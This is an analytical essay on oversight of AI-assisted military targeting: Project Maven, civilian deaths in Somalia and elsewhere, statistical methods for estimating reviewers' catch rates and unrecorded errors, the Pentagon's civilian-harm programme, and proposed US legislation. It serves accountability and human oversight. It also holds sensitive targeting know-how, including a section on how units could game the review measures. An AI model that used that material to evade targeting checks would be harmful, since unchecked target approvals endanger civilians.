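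The standard of proof affects the count too. Africa Command confirmed that it struck the area around Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* (2026), which relays Al Jazeera, reports that the command found too little evidence to link those strikes to 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths. The command requires a preponderance of evidence, meaning it must be more likely than not that its strikes were responsible. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there from 16 to 18 November, but its data combine deaths from air strikes and ground fighting and can't show who was responsible for each one.

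That standard may be reasonable for admitting responsibility, but it is a poor measure of errors. If investigators judge that each of ten strikes has a 40 percent chance of having hit civilians, they will record none, although the expected number is four. To provide useful feedback on errors, they should record the probability as well as the verdict.

### Checking the targets that reviewers rejected

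Reviewers also need to know whether they were right to reject a target. Damage assessments cover only buildings that were bombed, so a reviewer who rejects a warehouse that holds rockets may learn of the mistake only when someone fires them.

An assessor who checks only approved targets can estimate the residual error rate but not the catch rate. Reviewer B, from the earlier example, rejected 50 of 1,000 recommendations. Suppose an independent team re-examines all 50 rejections and a random 200 of the 950 approvals, and can determine whether each recommendation was wrong. It finds 40 wrong among the rejections and 13 among the sampled approvals.

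Thirteen in 200 is 6.5 percent, which suggests about 62 wrong approvals among the 950. Reviewer B therefore caught about 40 of 102 errors, or 39 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong approvals runs from 3.8 to 10.8 percent, which puts the catch rate between about 28 and 52 percent. The team needed the 50 rejected files to calculate a catch rate.

Rejected targets can be easier to check than approved ones because they are still standing. Staff can look at later drone footage or see whether new intercepts mention the address. But they should record what was there on the day of the decision, because rockets that arrived a month later wouldn't make the rejection wrong.

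### Estimating the errors nobody found

Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 strikes and 100 of the targets are wrong. The military's own assessors find 20 of these errors, so the recorded error rate is 2 percent while the true rate is 10 percent. Outside investigators, such as journalists or a monitoring group, find 40 of the errors, including eight that the assessors also found.

An assessor who has only the two lists can estimate the total from their overlap. The outside investigators found 8 of the 20 errors on the military's list, or 40 percent. If they found 40 percent of all errors, then their 40 came from a total of 100:

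estimated total = internal list × outside list / errors on both lists = 20 × 40 / 8 = 100

Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Only eight errors appear on both lists, so the estimate is rough, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 55 to 134 errors. The minimum is more certain, since the two lists contain 52 different errors. If every entry is genuine, at least 5.2 percent of the strikes were wrong.

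The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an error on one list is as likely as any other error to be on the other list. If they are not independent, the overlap changes, and so does the estimate.

| Errors on both lists | Estimated total | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | Outside reports prompt the military to investigate the same strikes |
| 8 | 100 | The lists are independent |
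| 4 | 200 | Outside investigators skip strikes the military has already admitted |

The lists can also overlap too much without either group influencing the other. Suppose half of the 100 errors happened in a city and half in remote villages. In the city, the military finds 30 percent of the errors and outsiders find 70 percent. In the villages, each finds 10 percent. The lists still contain 20 and 40 errors, but on average 11 now appear on both, and the formula gives 73 instead of 100 because both groups miss many of the same village strikes. Since both tend to learn of strikes that killed many people in places with phones and reporters, the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high.

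Poor record-keeping has the opposite effect. If staff fail to match three of the eight shared entries, the overlap falls to five and the estimate rises to 160. Dates and coordinates prevent this, but Africa Command has been publishing less of that information. Some of its announcements no longer include a strike's location or any casualty assessment, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026).

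The Somalia records also show how dependence between the lists can make the estimate useless. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts between 91 and 167 civilian deaths in 37 incidents, each with either reasonably good local reporting or US confirmation. US forces have confirmed five deaths, in five incidents. Because Airwars includes every death the US confirms, all five incidents are on both lists, and the formula gives 5 × 37 / 5, or 37. This is the number of incidents on Airwars' list, and it would be the same however many incidents both lists had missed.

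Estimating a country's total civilian deaths from an outside investigation is no more reliable. According to The Nation, Amnesty found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, but it could investigate only Lower Shabelle, a region near the capital. Applying that rate to every strike in the country would assume that those five were typical.

The lists also need to cover the same kind of event. Monitoring groups record harm to civilians, but assessing reviewers requires a count of wrong recommendations. These differ because a strike on a real rocket store can kill a passer-by, while a mistaken strike on an empty grain warehouse can hurt nobody. Unless investigators record whether the target itself was wrong, the estimate will measure civilian harm instead of wrong recommendations.

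### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

Testers can also measure the software's mistakes directly by comparing its labels with images that people have already checked. Maven's earliest models were even less accurate than the 60 percent reported for 2024. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, quotes press reporting that their accuracy was below 30 percent. The register links this low accuracy to use in new terrain. Both figures are out of date because the software has since changed.

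A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the software makes. "60 percent" could mean that it found 60 of 100 tanks, or that 60 of the 100 objects it marked as tanks were tanks. In the first case, it missed 40 tanks. In the second, it wrongly marked 40 objects as tanks, and if those were tractors, farmers could end up on the target list. Neither figure is the system's error rate for targeting, because correctly recognising a lorry doesn't show that anyone is allowed to attack it.

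*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home from work.

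Maven detected a vehicle that was there, so an accuracy test would count the detection as correct. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Unless that review changed the record, developers who relied on the record would find no error to correct.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

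Shabibi also examined whether Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US special forces received it at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Using Airwars' casualty records, Shabibi found that strikes and civilian deaths both rose after the software arrived, with at least 79 civilians killed in the following two years, according to Bureau of AI. Shabibi concludes that no evidence supports advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

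That conclusion is weaker than the headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, might suggest. The timing doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, and policy changes also contributed. The Intercept reported that the White House had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Strikes were also already increasing. Amnesty counted 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian.

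With more strikes, total civilian deaths can rise even if each strike becomes less dangerous to civilians. An older Airwars tally, reported in Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, lists 67 US actions and 59 to 157 alleged civilian deaths before Donald Trump's first term, and 276 actions and 134 to 174 alleged deaths during it. Total deaths probably rose, but deaths per action fell from 0.9–2.3 to 0.5–0.6. The drop doesn't show that Maven helped, because Trump's term began 11 months before Maven arrived, and local reporters may have missed a larger share of the deaths as strikes became more frequent.

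The most useful comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the military keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted. It could still be misleading if commanders used Maven mainly for harder targets.

The official count for these years was much lower. In early 2020, Africa Command said that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had harmed only two civilians, the woman and child killed in April 2018. Its own staff had tracked seven reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019, according to internal documents obtained by The Intercept. If the official figure were right, the rise in deaths would largely disappear, so the analysis depends on trusting Airwars' records over the command's. Africa Command later confirmed more deaths,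 which casts doubt on its early figure but doesn't show that Airwars' number is exact.

It can also be hard to find out whether a particular strike involved software. On 2 February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars asked about his death, a Central Command spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." Maven had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, but it may not have helped find the target of this one. An audit trail that named the software behind each recommendation would show whether it had.

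### Building a feedback loop

A feedback loop could start with a random sample of approved and rejected recommendations. Staff should draw the sample when reviewers make their decisions, before anyone knows how a strike turned out. If they wait for complaints, they will mostly re-examine strikes that killed people in places where someone could report it. A random sample also helps with the two-list estimate, because outside investigators' interests don't affect which strikes it includes.

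People from outside the unit that struck a target should re-examine it, using evidence that was not in the original file. If they only reread the file, they will probably repeat its mistakes. For the warehouse, they could look at later satellite images, call the wholesaler, or ask any troops who control the area to visit.

The team investigating past strikes should be able to answer "can't tell". Suppose it examines 200 approved targets and finds that 120 were right and 13 were wrong, but can't settle the other 67. The error rate could be anywhere from 6.5 percent, if all 67 were right, to 40 percent, if all were wrong. Dropping the unsettled cases gives 9.8 percent, but this assumes that they resemble the others. A log of confirmed errors in effect counts them as correct, which gives the lowest possible figure.

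At four hours per target, re-examining 200 targets takes 800 hours, or four weeks' work for five analysts. A larger war needn't require a much larger sample, because precision depends mainly on how many targets the team examines. A sample of 200 is about as precise for 13,000 strikes as for 1,000. Access is a bigger obstacle than analysts' time, because investigators may be unable to visit a site in enemy territory for years.

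Outside reports can fill some of these gaps if people have a way to make them. When Africa Command set up a reporting channel in 2020, critics quoted in Horn Observer's *US military sheds some light on civilian casualties from shadowy war* said it wouldn't help most victims, who lived in remote areas where internet was poor and smartphones were banned. They suggested letting clan elders report on families' behalf. In its *Interim Better Practice Recommendations for DoD* (2019), Airwars asked the Pentagon to treat allegations as a chance to learn, and noted that officials had sometimes denied major incidents and conceded them months later.

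The results then have to reach the people who can use them. The reviewer should see her original file next to the new evidence, and developers need to know which model version produced the recommendation. Whoever maintains the database needs the results to correct the entry.

Reviewers should learn about their correct decisions as well as their mistakes, because an officer who hears only about wrong approvals may start rejecting good targets. The software's training data also need accurate labels. If developers label every destroyed building as a correct recommendation, the grain warehouse will be recorded as a rocket store, and the next model may recommend more grain warehouses as targets.

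RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) notes that assessments of individual cases can show the military what happened but not why. At the time, the Pentagon had nobody assigned to analyse them together, as the Times had done. RAND contrasts this with the Air Force's safety investigations, which don't punish anyone and whose results go straight into preparations for the next missions.

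A review that doesn't punish staff encourages them to admit mistakes, but it can look like impunity to a family that has lost someone. None of the deadly failures the Times described led to a finding of wrongdoing. One way to reduce this conflict is to separate the inquiry in which staff can speak openly from the one that decides whether anyone broke the law.

An assessor can judge the loop by its coverage and its delay. Coverage is the share of decisions that someone re-examined. The assessor should also report how many re-examinations led to a clear answer and how many of those answers reached the reviewer. If an independent list of errors exists, the assessor can check how many of them the military found. In the example with 20 and 40 errors, the military had found only 8 of the outsiders' 40, or one in five.

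Delay is the time from the strike until the reviewer hears the result. Public admissions give a rough idea of it. The military first said in late 2024 that the strike that killed al-Rawi had probably killed civilians, and a report confirmed his death in July 2025, about 17 months after the strike, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The main phase of the air campaign against Iran lasted weeks, so a result that arrived after 17 months would have been too late to change it.

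The average delay has to include open cases. Africa Command's 2020 review covered 27 allegations, 20 of them closed and seven still open. An average of only the 20 closed cases would probably make the process look faster than it was, because the slowest cases are often still open.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Commanders could object that a pause during a battle would put their own troops at risk. A narrower rule could suspend one type of recommendation while people continue to nominate targets of that type themselves. Either rule would work only for errors that someone finds, so if assessors find one grave error in five, the other four would not trigger a pause or suspension.

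### The inspector general's findings

The United States had begun setting up much of this. In August 2022, after years of studies and bad publicity, the Pentagon adopted an action plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian casualties, and Sarah Holewinski had written that protecting civilians was a lesson US forces "have had to repeatedly relearn" (quoted by the blog emptywheel) and that it became a priority only under outside pressure.

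On 13 May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had made progress on the plan but had not fully met any of its 11 objectives by the deadline (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). The department had created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, hired staff and issued policies. After officials proposed in February 2025 to eliminate or sharply reduce the center, work stalled even though the defense secretary hadn't announced a decision. The steering committee stopped meeting, many staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm.

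The report isn't entirely consistent about how much progress had been made. According to the main text, seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete in February 2025, while an appendix lists six and five. The main text also describes the database as on track for October 2025, but according to the appendix it had proved unusable in user testing. The appendix is probably more reliable, since it covers the objectives one by one.

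Two of the gaps matter most for error feedback. The Joint Staff's instructions set no minimum standards for assessing harm, such as which questions to answer and which sources to consult, so two commands could investigate the same strike differently and reach different totals. The department also had no agreed measure of the plan's success. The inspector general notes that in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended setting performance goals for this purpose, but the department rejected the recommendation.

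Officials disputed parts of the report. The Joint Staff said the department already complied with federal law and couldn't speed up its five-phase process for sharing lessons without harming quality. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said that the center still had full-time staff and that a plan to ensure compliance was unnecessary. The inspectors considered both replies insufficient. They had written that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which the law requires it to have, while Just Security concluded that the department was already violating both the policy and the law.

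Two days after the report, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll that the Army was breaking the law. Driscoll replied that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The center's former head of harm assessments, quoted by The Intercept (2026), called the report a "whitewash" that understated how much the Pentagon had dismantled.

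Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Pete Hegseth Cut the CHMR Program in 2025?* (2026), which summarises a ProPublica investigation, says the CHMR programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen before the war on Iran. It says Central Command went from 16 specialists to one, although the Los Angeles Times put the original number at ten. Al Jazeera's Arabic service, citing The Intercept, reports that Southern Command, which covers Latin America, no longer has a way to receive reports of civilian casualties.

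Cuts like these can make the record look better. If the assessors in the two-list example had the staff to find only five errors instead of 20, the recorded error rate would fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, even though there were still 100 mistakes. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon reported that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025. It counted them without visiting sites or interviewing witnesses, and it was still assessing 15 incidents. Airwars thinks at least 258 civilians may have died.

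In May 2026, the commander of the Iran campaign said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. By July, the Pentagon had developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining civilian-protection work, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). If the assistant relies on the same databases as the targeting software, it may miss the same errors. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may yet restore part of the civilian-protection programme.

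## Combining the measures and judging a targeting unit

An assessor who runs all these tests on one unit will probably get conflicting results. Suppose an exercise gives two units the same 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. Unit A catches most of the errors but keeps patchy records, while Unit B completes every record but catches few errors.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 40% | 100% |
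| Wrong recommendations caught | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 of 900 (5%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| Recommendations approved | 895 | 976 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 40 | 85 |
| Residual error rate | 4.5% | 8.7% |

An inspector who saw only the records would prefer Unit B, which approves 45 more wrong targets than Unit A.

Because Unit A is more cautious, it also rejects 36 more correct targets than Unit B. By these numbers, a commander should prefer Unit B only if missing a correct target is more than 1.25 times as bad as attacking a wrong one. That might be true for a missile launcher about to fire, but it seems unlikely for most warehouses.

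Unit A's records still matter because investigators depend on them after a real strike, when they don't have the answer key that tells testers in an exercise what the unit caught. If Unit A documents its mistakes no better than its other approvals, 24 of its 40 wrong approvals will have incomplete records, and investigators may never learn how those mistakes happened.

### Why a minimum on each measure is safer than an average

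An army might want one score per unit. Here are invented results for both units on five measures, with a minimum for each.

| Measure | Unit A | Unit B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Files that got their full review time | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| Correct objections that commanders upheld | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Complete records | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Sampled decisions whose outcome reached the reviewer | 55% | 50% | 40% |
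| Average | 58% | 64% | |

Unit B has the higher average because its 60-point lead on records outweighs the 45 additional errors it missed. But if the catch rate counts for more than about 29 percent of the total and the other measures share the rest equally, Unit A scores higher. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide which unit ranks first, and Unit B can still raise its score without catching any more errors.

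If each measure has its own minimum, a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Both units fail, for different reasons. Unit A has to repair its records, and nobody should rely on Unit B to catch mistakes. The false rejection rate also needs a maximum, because a unit could reach the minimum catch rate by rejecting most of its files.

Minimums make it easier to fail by bad luck. If an adequate unit has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59 percent chance of passing them all. Larger tests reduce this risk. An assessor can also order a retest when a result is too close to the minimum to judge. Unit B's catch rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 23 percent, so it clearly fails the 50 percent minimum. A unit that caught 45 of 100 errors would have an interval of 36 to 55 percent and should take the test again. Until it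 passes, it shouldn't review the targets where a mistake would kill the most people.

### Choosing the pass marks

One possible standard is the error rate of trained analysts who work without the software. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the AI Guardrails Act, uses a similar comparison for autonomous weapons. It would let the defense secretary waive a ban on weapons that kill without appropriate human judgment, but only in extraordinary circumstances and only if the system's error rate is no higher than that of human operators. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that the Senate's military AI bills offer little guidance on what a successful test should show.

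A targeting unit could face the same comparison. If analysts without software choose wrong targets 5 percent of the time, Unit A passes with 4.5 percent and Unit B fails with 8.7 percent. The test conditions should match those in which the unit will work. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven's accuracy at recognising tanks dropped from 60 percent to 30 percent in snow.

Comparing error rates alone ignores the number of targets. On the first day of the Iran war, American forces reportedly selected ten times as many targets as they could process before they had Maven. Suppose analysts without software approve 100 targets in the time that Unit A approves 895. If the analysts have an error rate of 5 percent, they approve five wrong targets. Unit A has a lower error rate but approves 40 wrong targets. A pass mark should therefore also limit the number of wrong approvals in a given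 period.

The standard can also slip over time, because analysts who use the software every day may get worse at working without it. A unit compared with them would then pass more easily. The WARP Act, a bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the skills of military staff. A simple precaution is to measure analysts before the software arrives and never lower the standard below that result.

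A unit that already uses the software could compare its current process with the one the software replaced. Staff can re-review old target files if later investigations settled whether the targets were right, though such files may not be typical. Requiring the new process to be no worse than the old one is reasonable, but the old one may have been bad. Central Command, for example, had lost most of its civilian-harm specialists before the Minab strike, so a comparison with its staff at that time would set a low standard.

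A command can also base the required catch rate on the harm a mistake would cause. For example, it could decide to tolerate at most 10 wrong approvals per 1,000 recommendations for buildings in towns, and at most 50 for isolated military equipment. If 100 of every 1,000 recommendations in each group are wrong, reviewers must catch at least 90 of them for buildings in towns and at least 50 for equipment. Assuming its catch rate is the same for both groups, Unit A qualifies for equipment but not for buildings in towns. Unit B qualifies for neither.

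People could start to treat a limit of ten mistakes as permission to make ten. The limit should only determine whether a unit may use the software for a class of targets. It can't justify approving a particular target that a reviewer doubts. Because each standard has weaknesses, it seems safest to set one limit based on harm and another based on how unaided analysts perform, and apply whichever is stricter.

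### What should happen when a unit fails

Commanders should agree on the consequences of failing the test before it is run, because they will be reluctant to restrict a unit in the middle of an offensive. The consequences also have to fit the reason for the failure.

Sending recommendations more slowly helps a unit whose reviewers catch errors when they have time. If Unit B received 500 recommendations instead of 1,000 and nothing else changed, it would approve about 43 wrong targets, close to Unit A's 40. But 8.7 percent of its approvals would still be wrong. That percentage would fall only if reviewers used the extra time to catch more errors.

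Adding reviewers can work, but it takes many of them when each one catches few errors. Suppose every reviewer in Unit B catches 15 percent of errors, their misses are independent, and any of them can stop a target. The unit would need six reviewers per file to reach Unit A's catch rate, and together they would reject about 6 percent of correct targets. Finding out first why the reviewers miss so many errors would take fewer resources.

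If a unit does well on some targets and badly on others, the command can narrow its use of the software. Unit A could keep using it for isolated equipment and have people nominate targets in towns. For Unit A's records, a better remedy is to have the software block every approval until staff have filled in the legal reasons and the observation date. Suspending the unit would send its files to other reviewers, who might catch fewer errors.

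Suspending a unit's use of the software's recommendations makes sense when reviewers reject wrong and correct recommendations at about the same rate, when they can't stop a target they object to, or when the unit refuses the test. The suspension should end when the unit passes a new test with new cases, not after a fixed number of days. The unit can keep working without the recommendations in the meantime. If commanders decide that a battle leaves them no choice but to continue using them, one of the commanders should sign a dated exception so that someone can ask about the decision later.

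The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a weaker version of this idea. It would require reports to Congress twice a year on which AI systems and uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended, but it doesn't specify what test result should lead to a suspension. The bill also states that the Pentagon need not halt any ongoing operation while updating its policy.

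### How units could game the measures

If a pass mark affects careers, some people will look for the easiest way to reach it. A quota of rejections is the most obvious measure to game. Suppose a command tells Unit B to reject 5 percent of recommendations. The unit already rejects 24 of 1,000, so it meets the quota by rejecting another 26 at random. On average, those 26 include about two wrong targets and 24 correct ones, so the catch rate rises only from 15 to 17 percent. Commands can counter this by setting no quota and judging the catch rate together with the false rejection rate.

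Officers can also leave files open while they do something else. Questioning them about the file after randomly chosen approvals can detect this. If an officer leaves 30 percent of files unread, ten such questions have a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one unread file. The questions have to vary, because if they are always about the date of the image, officers will learn to look up only that.

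Copied reasons are harder to detect now that a language model can reword the same paragraph for every target. Testers can give an officer two files, several days apart, that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether families sleep in the targeted warehouse. If the officer gives the same reasons for both, even in different words, those reasons probably didn't come from the evidence.

A unit that writes its own seeded cases can make them easy. Suppose its reviewers catch 70 percent of easy errors and 20 percent of hard ones. They would catch 60 percent of the errors in a test with 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, but only 30 percent in a test with 20 easy errors and 80 hard ones. People outside the unit should write the cases and give them to a panel of reviewers from elsewhere. If the panel catches nearly every error, the cases are too easy. Testers should also choose who takes the test,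 because a unit that makes the choice itself will send its best officers.

### Who should run the tests

The unit itself can test most often. It knows its own files and can use the results for training the next morning. But its commander has an interest in a good score, so these practice tests shouldn't decide whether the unit may use the software.

A test agency is better placed to write the cases, keep them secret and compare units. In the United States, the Senate's version of the defense bill would give a related job to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who would check that AI systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), while the bill would add to its work.

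The office that buys or runs the software shouldn't set the pass mark, because a unit's failure could also count against the office's product. At the Pentagon, Maven belongs to the former Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). That office can still supply data and model versions.

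An inspector general can check the testers' work, compare test results with real strikes and examine classified records that universities and human rights groups can't see. The Pentagon's inspector general has already audited the department's civilian-harm programme. Such audits are too infrequent to replace regular tests. An outside body, such as a legislature's audit office or a team from an allied force, could repeat a sample of the tests. It would need security clearance and the right to choose the sample itself.

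A practical division of the work would have the unit practise every month, the test agency decide whether it passes, and the inspector general audit both. An outside body could then report the rates to the legislature without naming any targets.

### What the American rules cover

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first published in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Lyngaas points out in a CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the directive leaves open which levels are appropriate.

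The directive concerns weapon systems, so it doesn't clearly cover software that only draws up a list of targets for people to consider. The House bill would extend it to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including software for developing targets and choosing weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change", which suggests that the directive doesn't already cover such software in full.

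A new version of the directive may be coming. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and press coverage in mid-September still referred to the 2023 version.

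Legal reviews of new weapons can't replace measuring how well a unit checks targeting recommendations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are party to it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States isn't a party, but its own policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. Even if it does, a review before the software enters service can't show how well a particular headquarters will check its output two years later.

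The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy pushes for faster adoption and calls for an AI-first force, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads the order as implying that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The "any lawful use" standard covers what people may legally do with the software and doesn't require anyone to measure how well they check it.

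### What Congress has proposed

The defense act that Congress passed for fiscal year 2026 includes a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, a legal research group. In June 2026, the House and Senate armed services committees approved bills for fiscal year 2027 that go further. The Senate version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons.

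Several senators had introduced separate bills that also cover decision support. Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems whose AI generates, prioritises or recommends targets. Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists both intelligence support for lethal targeting and time-sensitive decision support among its high-consequence uses.

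The table compares the five measures with the nearest provisions that Just Security and Liang describe.

| Measure | Nearest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Senate defense bill: tests in realistic conditions. Schiff: assessments of how people and machines interact | Which catch rate is good enough |
| Review time | None | How long reviewers need, and how many files they can handle |
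| Contestability | Senate defense bill: training to question, override or disengage AI. Gillibrand: further human review of uncertain outputs | Whether objections stop a strike |
| Audit trail | Senate defense bill: records of the data and logic behind target selection. Kelly: records of targeting decisions | What a record must contain for someone to reconstruct the decision |
| Error feedback | Senate defense bill: a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Whether staff look for mistaken strikes that nobody reported |

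The Senate's defense bill comes closest to a full set of safeguards, but a unit with Unit B's results could probably satisfy it. The unit's officers could have the training, the override button and the records and still miss 85 of 100 errors. The bill also adopts Slotkin's ban on autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment but omits her waiver, which required the comparison with human error rates.

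None of the provisions in the 2027 bills had become law by mid-November 2026. The two chambers were still negotiating a joint text, and Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it at the same time as the defense budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, so the final text may be weaker than the Senate's.

### Hearings and questions

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), explicitly includes decision support systems. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be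 enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations. They wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access. Their letter, described in Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use*, cites two reported failures: the use of outdated location data in the Minab strike, and an operation at sea that US forces called off after a special operations command in the Pacific distributed intelligence that may have contained false information generated by AI.

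The letter is based on public reports, and the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure. The senators also asked the inspectors to look for undisclosed serious failures. That could be the most useful request, because a review of known cases can't show how often errors occur. In a late October letter to Trump, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cited the same two incidents, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They mainly wanted a briefing on how the president himself uses AI chatbots.

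Lawmakers had already asked about human review in March, when more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the Minab strike. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes their questions, including whether and when people review the AI's output and whether a person had verified the school as a target. These questions were reasonable two weeks after the strike, but the Pentagon could truthfully answer that a person reviews every target before approval without revealing whether that person catches 60 percent of errors or 15 percent.

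*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) lists what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. To find out whether review is meaningful, a committee could ask each command for its latest catch and false rejection rates, the time per file on its busiest day, and the share of correct objections that stopped a target. It could also ask for the share of approvals with complete records and the share of re-examined strikes whose results reached the reviewer. It would also be useful to know if a command has never measured these things.

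### The talks in Geneva

International negotiations have concentrated on autonomous weapons. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Banner and Backbone, more than 100 states wanted new law, but Russia's objections blocked the mandate, and the United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty. The parties agreed only to keep working by consensus on a text that might not be legally binding, and to aim for 2028. This account comes from a newsletter that relays other reporting, so the details need some caution.

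A treaty might not have covered targeting software anyway, because the definition under discussion covers only systems that engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The campaign group Article 36 has asked states to address AI-led targeting systems as well, arguing that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation.

### The Pentagon's position

The Pentagon holds that existing law and command responsibility are enough. Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

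There is a good case for this position. The law of war applies whatever technology a force uses, and it already requires commanders to take feasible precautions. Detailed rules can also become outdated. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress, but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. A rule written for a system that recognises 60 percent of tanks might needlessly restrict one that recognises 95 percent.

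But responsibility mostly determines who must answer for a strike afterwards. A commander can be fully responsible for Unit B's 85 wrong approvals and still have no way to notice them. Existing law may already give commanders a reason to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation into the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. A commander who never asked for the reviewers' catch rate would have to explain why, and one who knew it was 15 percent would have much less reason to rely on their approval than one whose reviewers catch 90 percent of errors.
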